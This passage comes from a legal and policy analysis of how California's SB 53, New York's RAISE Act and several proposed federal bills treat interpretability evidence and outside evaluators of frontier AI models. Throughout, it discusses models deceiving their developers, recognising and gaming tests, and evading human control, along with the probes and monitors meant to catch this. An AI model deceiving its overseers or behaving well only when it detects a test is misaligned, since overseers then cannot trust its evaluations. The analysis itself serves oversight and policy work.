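More access also can't make up for a lack of agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that can be cleanly checked and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is especially true of interpretability, where an auditor can confirm that a company ran its probe, but researchers haven't agreed on what score would show that a model is safe. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement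 that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### What the laws would make public

A company that relies on embedded evaluators to assess catastrophic risk has to include them in its framework. In California, one sentence saying that the company invites independent teams to test its models might be enough. New York's requirement to describe this "in detail" probably means saying what the evaluators examine and roughly what access they get, which would show whether they have access to activations. A six-week pilot is a harder case, because the company could say that it was an experiment and not yet part of how it handles third-party assessment.

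The transparency report is due only when a company releases a frontier model, so an exercise that isn't tied to a release can fall outside it. METR, for example, designed its early 2026 report to assess companies rather than particular models. The clause on evaluators also comes straight after the one on assessments made under the framework, and is most naturally read as covering outsiders' part in those assessments. A company could argue that separate outside evaluations are therefore not covered. OpenAI has said that independent evaluations "supplement" the ones it conducts under its Preparedness Framework, which might suggest that they are separate. The argument is weak where the company relied on an outsider's result when it judged the risk, and the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's voluntary policy, not the framework it has under the law.

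On that reading, if OpenAI uses Apollo's or METR's findings to decide that a new frontier model is safe to release, its transparency report has to mention them. The reporting duty doesn't clearly cover Goodfire's work, which mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, unless OpenAI relies on the results in a catastrophic-risk assessment or its framework counts the work as a safeguard. The report could therefore properly name Apollo and METR, which studied transcripts, but omit Goodfire, which studied the model's internals.

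State officials might learn more than the public, because the internal-use summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, and neither law limits this to assessments the company carried out itself. Apollo is checking whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which closely fits that description. Transluce's findings on an internal-only model, which it can't publish, might also fit if they concern a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have to summarise them for officials in confidence.

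The required detail is slight in every case. For a model released next spring, this would probably satisfy the clause on evaluators in both states:

> Apollo Research and METR assessed the model's alignment before release, using selected checkpoints and training records.

It doesn't reveal whether anyone looked at activations, how long the teams had, or what the company refused to show them. Transluce has promised to publish the conditions it worked under, following the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, so it will tell readers more about its access than either statute requires OpenAI to disclose.

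A company has less freedom if it uses its evaluators as a selling point. For example, the ban on misleading statements would cover an announcement that independent experts had "examined the model from the inside and found no deception" if they had only read the company's risk report.

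## How the state duties could be widened or struck down

The office that administers New York's RAISE Act can make rules, so it could probably require developers to report their interpretability work without a new law, but it probably couldn't require them to do any. California has no agency with a comparable power, so adding a disclosure topic there would take a new act. In both states, the First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Since December 2025, the federal government has also been trying to eliminate state AI laws. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have blocked any part of either state's law.

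### New York's rulemaking power

The power comes from section 1429 of the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate. It authorises the office "to adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The section gives an expressly open-ended list of examples, including information about an incident after it has happened and sending safety frameworks to the office.

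A duty to disclose whether and how a company used interpretability fits the second sentence well, because it requires only information, and that information helps readers judge a safety claim.

A developer's best objection is that the legislature wrote "adopt" in the first sentence and only "consider" in the second, so perhaps the office may study new requirements but not impose them. But the office needs no permission to study something, and section 1422 already has it recommend changes to the act in its annual report, so the second sentence would add nothing if "consider" meant only that. The section's heading, "Rulemaking authority", also supports the office's power to impose requirements. I expect a court to agree with the office, though the drafting is poor enough to make a lawsuit likely.

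The office could avoid that argument by using the first sentence to define "in detail" so that a framework must state what kinds of evidence the company relies on. This wouldn't work for the transparency report, because "in detail" doesn't apply to it.

Requiring the work itself is much harder to justify. The second sentence covers only reporting and publication, and no provision the office could implement under the first requires any particular test. New York's courts also restrict agencies that stretch a general power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's ban on indoor smoking because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks in 2014 for similar reasons. Among other things, these courts consider whether legislators have already fought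 over the question. In 2025, New York's legislators passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and they repealed it the next year, so a rule imposing new safety tests would look like an attempt to reopen the compromise.

| Possible rule | Likely authority |
|---|---|
| State whether the risk assessment used weights or activations | Good, under the second sentence |
| Summarise methods and error rates the company has already measured | Good, under the second sentence |
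| Explain in the framework how the company would notice deception that leaves no trace in transcripts | Fairly good, as a definition of "in detail" |
| Measure how often a deception probe misses | Weak, because it requires new research |
| Run a deception probe before every release | Very weak |
| Apply any of these to models under 10^26 operations | None, because the statute sets the threshold |

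The fourth row shows how a reporting rule can turn into a testing rule. A company can't report a miss rate it has never measured. The office could avoid this by asking only for results the company already has, or a statement that it has none.

The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has imposed technical requirements before. Since 2017 its cybersecurity rules have required banks and insurers to use measures such as multi-factor authentication and penetration testing. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that the department may seek a similar leading role in AI. But the department licenses and supervises banks and insurers under much broader laws, whereas AI developers only have to register with it.

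Where the office puts a new disclosure could also affect whether developers can redact trade secrets from it. The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish a compliant document required "under this article", which probably includes one that a rule requires. The right to redact trade secrets covers only documents published to comply with section 1421. A separate interpretability report created under section 1429 might therefore carry the penalties without the redaction right. The office could fix this by adding the disclosure to the existing transparency report or by copying the redaction clause into its rule. Otherwise, developers would have a much stronger reason to sue.

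### What New York has done so far

The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and has at least one full-time employee. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director in September and will oversee the law's introduction.

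DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit, which was still hiring, to enforce the RAISE Act and develop policy proposals.

No proposed rule on the contents of frameworks or transparency reports appears to be public. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposal and accept comments for 60 days, so a rule proposed on the day the act takes effect, 1 January 2027, is very unlikely to be in force before March.

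New York could also share the information it already collects. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If a developer described a probe study in its internal-use summary for New York, officials in other states could read about it even if their own laws didn't require the summary. The clause that allows this sharing wouldn't clearly cover a new kind of report created by rule, so the office would have to provide for sharing those reports too.

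Some legislators want much more than new reporting rules. At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- Examiners licensed by the state would independently evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments.
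- Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and within 72 hours on significant increases in a model's risk.
- DIGIT could limit the computing power used for training and automated research where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York.

The bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, even those with little revenue because they have no product yet.

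The examiners matter most for interpretability. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers to test the companies' claims. An examiner with that background might well ask for activations, but a company would have to hand them over only if the bill gave examiners that access. StateScoop's account mentions no specific right to model internals.

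The sponsors will also need to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, because New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026. Governor Hochul may be more receptive than she was. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, calls her recent position a significant about-face, since she had succeeded in weakening the original act a year earlier.

### California needs a new act

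DWT points out that SB 53 gives no agency broad power to make rules. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that recognise an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but neither can add to the topics companies must disclose. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among California's early design choices. In New York, DIGIT could set the required level of detail by rule. A California agency could publish advice on it, which a company could ignore unless the attorney general persuaded a court that the company's framework broke the statute.

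A new law now looks fairly likely. Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on requiring outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independently verifying safety frameworks, and making companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The resulting recommendations of 18 November go beyond disclosure. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

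Two of these ideas could affect interpretability without mentioning it. Testing during training would give evaluators a reason to study saved copies of the model as it develops, and probes and circuit analysis of those copies could show when a tendency first appeared. If the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, one standard could require evidence that a model hadn't behaved well merely because it recognised the test. A company might meet that standard by suppressing the activation pattern linked to recognising tests, or by running a better behavioural experiment. The legislature may not write anything so specific, since SB 53 lost most of its detail on testing between July and September 2025.

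The new legislature first meets on 7 December 2026, so no bill carrying the recommendations could have reached it before then. An ordinary act passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless the legislature made it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session in September, but Becerra's pledge suggests that the work will fall to the next governor.

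### What a government can make a company say

How strong a justification the First Amendment demands for a disclosure duty depends on the kind of statement the law compels.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to add that losing clients might still owe costs. Under this test, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, accepts interests other than preventing deception, including public health and safety.

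If the speech isn't commercial, or the state is really demanding an opinion, a court will usually apply strict scrutiny. The state then has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely can.

A true statement can also fail the lenient test if its subject is too controversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but it concerned services the clinics didn't provide, and the Court called abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

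The Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California's AB 587 had required large social media companies to report to the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The court held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment, and that calling the law a transparency measure didn't change this. It reasoned that the provisions required more than a description of a product, because a company can't define hate speech without taking a position on a heated political question. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

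The court's discussion of narrower alternatives is helpful to anyone drafting an interpretability clause. The court suggested that the state might have asked companies only whether they moderated certain categories of content, without making them define those categories publicly. It didn't promise to uphold such a law, but it evidently thought this would burden speech less.

California has fared better in a more recent case over AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case went on. He found that xAI hadn't identified its alleged secrets specifically enough, and that the law required information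 about datasets, not the company's opinion of them. The preliminary ruling didn't end the case or bind other judges, but it is the closest precedent so far for a duty to describe how a company builds its models.

### Facts and interpretation in an interpretability report

A duty to report interpretability findings would fall somewhere between the two California cases. Take Anthropic's figure of 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. It contains three statements that a court might treat differently:

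1. A judge model gave 43 per cent of the audit transcripts a score of 6 or more. This is a fact about what Anthropic did.
2. In those transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. This is an interpretation that another researcher could dispute after looking at the same activations.
3. The risk of the model evading control is nevertheless low. This is a judgement, and its subject is politically contentious.

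The first is close to the information AB 2013 requires, and a state could probably compel it. The second is harder because, although interpretability isn't a political subject like hate speech, "uncontroversial" could exclude a scientific claim that experts dispute. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring the company to report the measurement and method, while letting it choose whether to explain the result in its own words. The disclosure would be less useful to readers, who need to know what a score of 6 represents, but the definition of the scale is a fact about the method and could be part of the duty.

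The third statement isn't a new problem, because SB 53 already requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A challenger could compare this duty with AB 587 and argue that it forces a company to take a position on whether AI is dangerous, which is politically disputed. Spangler reports that the President has called the worst-case scenarios a "hoax". I find the comparison weak. AB 587 made companies define contested categories of other people's speech, whereas SB 53 makes a developer report on tests it chooses for its own product. The developer can conclude that the risk is negligible without violating the law. Still, the decision in X Corp. depended on how closely a disclosure resembled an opinion, and "we judge the risk to be low" does resemble one.

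California would also need to show what purpose the disclosure serves. SB 53's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, cite accountability, competition and public trust, as well as the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. These interests are serious, but it might be harder to show that disclosing a probe's error rate advances them, given how much researchers disagree about what probes can establish. Under the lenient test, a reasonable connection is enough. Under strict scrutiny, a company could argue that confidential reports to the state would protect the public just as well as publication.

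A company that did no interpretability work might object that even a yes-or-no question implies it should have done some. Courts have accepted disclosures with that kind of implication. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, although producers complained that the labels would lead shoppers to prefer meat from American animals. A developer could also explain its choice next to its answer, whereas a meat label has little room for explanation.

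Trade secrets would probably cause fewer problems, as long as the redaction right applies. After the AB 2013 ruling, a developer would also be wise to name the specific secret it could lose, such as the examples used to train a probe, rather than claim that all its interpretability research is secret.

X Corp. doesn't bind courts in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. If New York lost a case over one part of the RAISE Act, the rest of the act could still stand, because its severability clause confines a judgment to the part in dispute. If DIGIT adopted an interpretability rule and a court struck it down, the framework and incident duties would survive.

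### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December 2025. It favours a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy and opens several lines of attack on state laws:

| Part of the order | What it could do to SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department | Sue to have the law struck down | The government still needs a winning legal argument |
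| A Commerce Department review of burdensome state laws, including disclosure duties that may violate the First Amendment | Identify the law as a target | Being on a list has no effect on whether a law is valid |
| A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | Displace conflicting state reporting rules | It is doubtful that Congress gave the FCC power over AI models |
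| Conditions on some federal broadband funding | Put pressure on the state to repeal or not enforce the law | The state can keep the law and contest the conditions |

The order doesn't invalidate any state law by itself. JD Supra's legal alert *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that a challenge would require further agency action or a court case, and advises companies to assume that both states' requirements remain fully in effect.

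The task force's options in court aren't especially strong. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Both frontier laws affect companies and models outside their states, but they treat local and out-of-state developers alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that imposed most of its costs on farmers elsewhere, and it rejected the idea that such effects make a law almost automatically invalid. A First Amendment claim looks more promising, at least against a rule that required interpretations or opinions.

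The FCC route would matter most for interpretability, because a weak federal disclosure standard could replace stronger state ones. But an agency can displace state law only within the authority Congress has given it. In 2019, a federal appeals court threw out the part of an FCC order that tried to block all state net neutrality rules, because the FCC lacked the authority. The FCC lost even though it had a history of regulating broadband, and it has no such history with AI models.

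The administration has also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development", in its March 2026 National Policy Framework, as DWT reports. A draft House bill, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, uses similar language. A safety framework that covers training and internal use plainly concerns development. But a state could argue that requiring a transparency report at release regulates what a company tells the public about a finished product. Unless a preemption clause is clear about this, the courts would have to decide which parts of each law survive.

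In spring 2026, DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge. As of early December, no task force suit against either law appears to be public, nor does any federal agency action displacing them. But the White House hasn't changed its position. In September, an official told Newsday that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

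In both states, the state agency can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer can then choose to comply with the federal standard instead. In New York, the developer must still send DIGIT copies of its federal reports, and failing to meet the federal standard would violate the state act. This arrangement covers only incidents, so a developer that reported a deceptive model to the federal government would still need a framework under New York law describing how it looks for deception.

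## Federal research funding and bills in Congress

Federal policy supports funding interpretability research but does not require developers to do it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to invest in it, and three agencies have since announced a programme called AI Forge. Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would go well beyond the state laws by having outsiders test frontier models and letting the government block dangerous ones. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government set binding safety standards, which could in principle require evidence from a model's internals.

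### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. One short passage, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, covers interpretability together with control (making AI systems reliably do what their operators intend) and robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). According to the passage, technologists know roughly how language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a specific output. That makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake.

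California and New York passed their laws to reduce catastrophic risk, whereas the plan is meant to remove an obstacle to wider use of AI. The aims overlap because a military commander and a state regulator would both want to know whether an AI agent will ignore its instructions. But research funded for the military may concentrate on systems that fail at their task, while the state laws also address systems that do their task well but deceive their developer.

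The plan recommends three actions on interpretability:

1. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) should lead a technology programme on all three subjects. Its partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models.
2. The forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research, should give the three subjects priority.
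3. Several agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, should organise a hackathon in which American academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security flaws.

All three are instructions to agencies, so a developer that does no interpretability work isn't breaching the plan, and nobody could sue it for ignoring the passage. The plan isn't a statute, so agencies need money from Congress to carry it out, and a later administration could drop it.

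Government contracts could affect developers more directly. The plan tells agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The Defense Department could similarly require evidence from a model's internals before buying it for use in combat, though the plan doesn't propose this. The public might learn little from such a contract, because both state laws allow redactions for national security and don't cover risks from lawful federal activity.

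The plan is less supportive of state regulation. It tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on AI-related funding, and asks the FCC to assess whether those rules interfere with its work. The December 2025 executive order took up both ideas. The plan also says the federal government shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation, but it doesn't say whether a disclosure law would qualify.

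### AI Forge

In June 2026, DARPA, NSF and CAISI announced AI Forge, the programme that the first recommendation called for. At a workshop in January, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies had discussed which problems mattered most. The resulting agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets out 15 research challenges, five for each of the three subjects. The agencies plan to revise it every six months.

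Universities will lead the projects. A forum of universities, companies and government representatives will choose and manage them, with a non-profit as administrator. The planned awards are about $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, but these described what university teams could do and were not applications for money. The forum was due to launch in summer 2026, according to NSF. DARPA's page on the programme still listed no awards in October.

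Even the largest award would pay for only a small team, so the money may matter less to researchers than the programme's promised access to computing power and models on the scale that leading companies use. The agenda doesn't specify whether this access includes weights and activations. A team that could only send prompts to a company's model couldn't trace a circuit in it, and would have to do that work on an open model and hope the result also applied to the company's. The Action Plan notes that rigorous academic experiments often need the weights.

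The agenda defines interpretability as making "the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". That is much broader than examining weights and activations, and only one of the five interpretability challenges clearly needs access to them:

| Challenge | What researchers would try to do | Does it need model internals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causal interpretability | Identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress | Yes |
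| 2. Failures over long tasks | Find out why a system failed after many steps, using only what is visible from outside | No, by design |
| 3. Automated interpretability | Generate explanations for different users and check that they are true | Not necessarily |
| 4. Interpretability of agents | Explain why an agent took a particular series of actions | Partly, since an agent's plans and memory are often text |
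| 5. AI in scientific discovery | Judge scientific results from systems that know more than human experts | No |

Suppose a military planning agent makes a bad decision at step 400 of a task, and researchers use only the logs to trace the cause to a misleading message it received at step 12. Under AI Forge's definition, this would count as interpretability, although it is analysis of the system's inputs and outputs. If New York's office borrowed that federal definition for a disclosure rule, a company could truthfully say it used interpretability without having recorded any activations. A rule that named weights and activations would avoid this problem.

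Some work on internals also appears under the other subjects. The suggested approaches to one control challenge include steering a model's activations to correct an agent while it is working. Those for another include representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts internally. A third challenge concerns agents that recognise a test and game it, a problem Anthropic also measured in Mythos 5.2. The programme could therefore fund more research on internals than the table indicates, or much less, depending on which proposals the forum chooses.

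DARPA justifies the public money by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly true for interpretability, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire already fund much of it. The argument is stronger for testing interpretability methods. A company has little commercial reason to publish how often its probe fails, and AI Forge seeks explanations that other people can verify. The agenda warns that automated explanations could be fluent but unfaithful, which would lead users to trust a system too much.

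### How research could become a legal duty

Research can affect the state laws through the topic on standards, which requires a safety framework to address national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Suppose a university team funded by AI Forge finds a reliable way to check whether a deception probe responds to deception itself or to something that merely accompanied it in the training examples. The result could reach developers as follows:

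1. The team shows that the check works on several models, including at least one from a leading company.
2. Most large developers adopt it, which would make it a plausible consensus best practice, or NIST publishes guidance recommending it, which would make it a plausible national standard.
3. Large frontier developers then have to take it into account when they describe their approach to standards, and New York requires that description to be detailed.
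4. A company that writes in its framework that it will use the check has to do so.

The topic on standards probably doesn't require a company to adopt any particular standard, so successful research would be more likely to create a duty to explain than a duty to examine activations.

It would also take years. A one-year project starting in early 2027 would finish in early 2028, and other developers would then need time to try the method. Formal guidance takes longer. In January 2021, Congress asked NIST for a voluntary framework on managing AI risk, and NIST published it in January 2023. At that pace, national guidance resulting from the project would arrive around 2030. A best practice could emerge sooner for probes that detect misuse, but probably not for checks on deception, regardless of funding.

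The promised Strategic Plan could bring more research into this process. It would guide all federal AI research spending, while AI Forge is a single programme with a military purpose. If NSF, for example, gave priority to interpretability across its ordinary grants, academics could study deception or auditing methods without having to show that their work helps national security. Like AI Forge, though, the plan would be guidance for agencies and wouldn't by itself turn any method into a standard.

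### What the three proposals have in common

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do none of these things.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
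|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government-set safety standards |
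| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't mention interpretability, but it is short and could easily have left out a clause on it. Whether a law mentions interpretability may matter less than whether it gives evaluators a right to a model's activations and lets somebody reject a safety case that rests on outputs alone. The state laws do neither of these things.

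### The FRONTIER Act

FRONTIER began in June 2026 as part of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, from Trahan and the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. Under that draft, according to a summary from Obernolte's office, CAISI would have developed voluntary guidelines, best practices and standards for AI security, including for interpretability.

Federal law would not have required developers to follow the voluntary guidelines. The guidelines would have mattered more in California and New York, where a company's framework has to address national standards. A CAISI guideline on interpretability would be an obvious example of such a standard, so a modest federal clause could have helped turn research into a state duty several years sooner.

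The draft was weaker on incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out deceptive techniques that a model uses to get around its developer's controls, the category in the state laws for which evidence from activations matters most. But an incident didn't need to have caused actual harm, so a loss of control that injured nobody might have been reportable. Reports would then have covered more of the events that companies now keep to themselves.

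After taking comments for seven weeks, the sponsors turned the draft's Commerce Department provisions into the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. The July version required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It also kept the state laws' compute threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If many Claude models are below that threshold, as Kaplan's statement suggests, the federal act would not have covered them either.

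The July bill didn't prescribe how to test models. Fathom, which supports the bill, says companies and their auditors would answer to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government would license competing verification organisations, which could improve their methods over time. It could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's work didn't hold up in practice.

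This would allow a verifier to specialise in model internals. It could offer to test a company's deception probe on examples the company had never seen, and advertise that as a more thorough audit. But if developers chose their own verifiers, many might prefer one that asked for less access and finished sooner. The threat of losing a licence would discourage careless work, but mostly after a failure had been discovered, and deception that an audit missed might not be discovered for a long time.

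The July version could also have stopped the states from filling the gap. According to Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. A new California act requiring companies to disclose their interpretability work would count as a law on risk disclosures. It is less clear whether the July version would have overridden a New York rule, because the state would be issuing it under an existing act.

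Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. It is still the least prescriptive of the three, so its main addition to the state duties would be outside checks on companies' claims, backed by the power to block a model. How much those checks involved the model's internals would depend on the verifiers.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

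Requiring approval before release would let a regulator make companies resolve weak evidence first. Suppose a company's behavioural tests find no deception, but its system card says the model often recognised the tests. Under the state laws, the company can publish the card and release the model the same day. A licensing authority could withhold approval until the company showed that the model hadn't behaved better because it recognised the tests.

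Licensing could also work against interpretability. A regulator that has to approve or reject a model needs criteria that companies can understand in advance and that would survive a challenge in court. Benchmark scores are easier to turn into such criteria than probes, which have no agreed pass mark. A cautious regulator might therefore rely on behavioural tests and treat evidence from a model's internals as optional, and companies would then spend their effort on the behavioural tests.

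Evaluators' access would therefore be important. In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies who would evaluate and report the risks, and for a law requiring them at every company. Monitors inside a company would see more than the finished model, but they would still need explicit permission to study its activations.

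### The SAFE AI Act

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing. They would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them to customers or internally. State officials, by contrast, may first learn of a model's internal use from a summary sent up to three months later. Testing before internal use could affect a company's decision to use agents on its own code and monitoring systems.

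Models would also have to meet government safety standards. This provision is the clearest route in any of the three proposals from encouraging interpretability to requiring it. Like the baseline standards proposed in California, a federal standard might require evidence that a model's good behaviour in a test didn't depend on recognising the test. If officials decided that outputs alone couldn't provide that evidence, they could ask for an analysis of the model's activations, or they could decide that the methods for such an analysis weren't ready. The draft would leave that choice to officials, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave it to the company.

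CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. If it didn't ban such research, CAISI would have to decide what oversight counts as meaningful. If agents made 10,000 changes to a company's training code each week and staff could read only 200, a probe could pick out the 200 most suspicious changes for review. This would use reviewers' time better than random sampling, but only if the probe caught most of the harmful changes. CAISI would probably want to see the probe's error rate before accepting it as part of the oversight.

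The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could partly correct an incentive in the state laws, under which a company that doesn't look for deception may have fewer incidents to report. Under the draft, that company would still have to pay for the damage its agents did. Suppose a company's agents have a 2 per cent chance each year of breaking into another business and causing $50 million in losses, for an expected cost of $1 million a year. A probe that let staff stop half of these attacks would save an average of $500,000 a year, which might well exceed the cost of running it and investigating its false alarms.

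The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking for comments on the text. The outline also covers safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, so companies would face some duties twice. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) and wants states to remain free to adopt stronger protections.

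It isn't always obvious which of two rules is stronger. New York might require companies to publish how often their probes fail to detect deception, while federal evaluators might test the same probes and keep the results confidential. The public would learn more under the state rule, but the federal rule would be a better check on the company's claims. If federal law required secrecy, a company could argue that it couldn't obey both, and courts normally resolve a direct conflict in favour of federal law. The final text could avoid this conflict by expressly preserving state disclosure duties.

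Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in July 2027, government evaluators might not begin work until January 2029. The delay would at least give CAISI, a partner in the AI Forge programme, time to use results from the programme's first projects.

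### Prospects in the next Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed lapses. A September record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version of FRONTIER, which had sponsors from both parties, as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Schiff introduced MONITOR with one month left in the current Congress. Supporters of all three proposals will almost certainly have to introduce them in the new Congress.

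Democrats will then control both houses, which helps all three bills. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and President Trump would have to sign any bill that passed unless two-thirds of each house overrode his veto. Republican support therefore matters, and SAFE is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER bill with Trahan, hasn't formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

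In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NIST, set out six principles for addressing catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Cantwell would normally become the committee's chair in January and could strongly influence which bill advances. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would try to pass their own bill in the final weeks of the old Congress. One candidate was a reported bill from the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but in October it seemed far from agreement.

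Emergency powers may have the best chance of winning support from both parties. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has backed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. A law limited to that would do little for interpretability work, although evidence from a model's internals might occasionally help justify a shutdown order before the model does harm. Binding technical standards are likely to meet more resistance. If negotiators dropped them to win votes, as California's legislators dropped much of the detail on testing from SB 53, companies would remain free to rely on behavioural tests.

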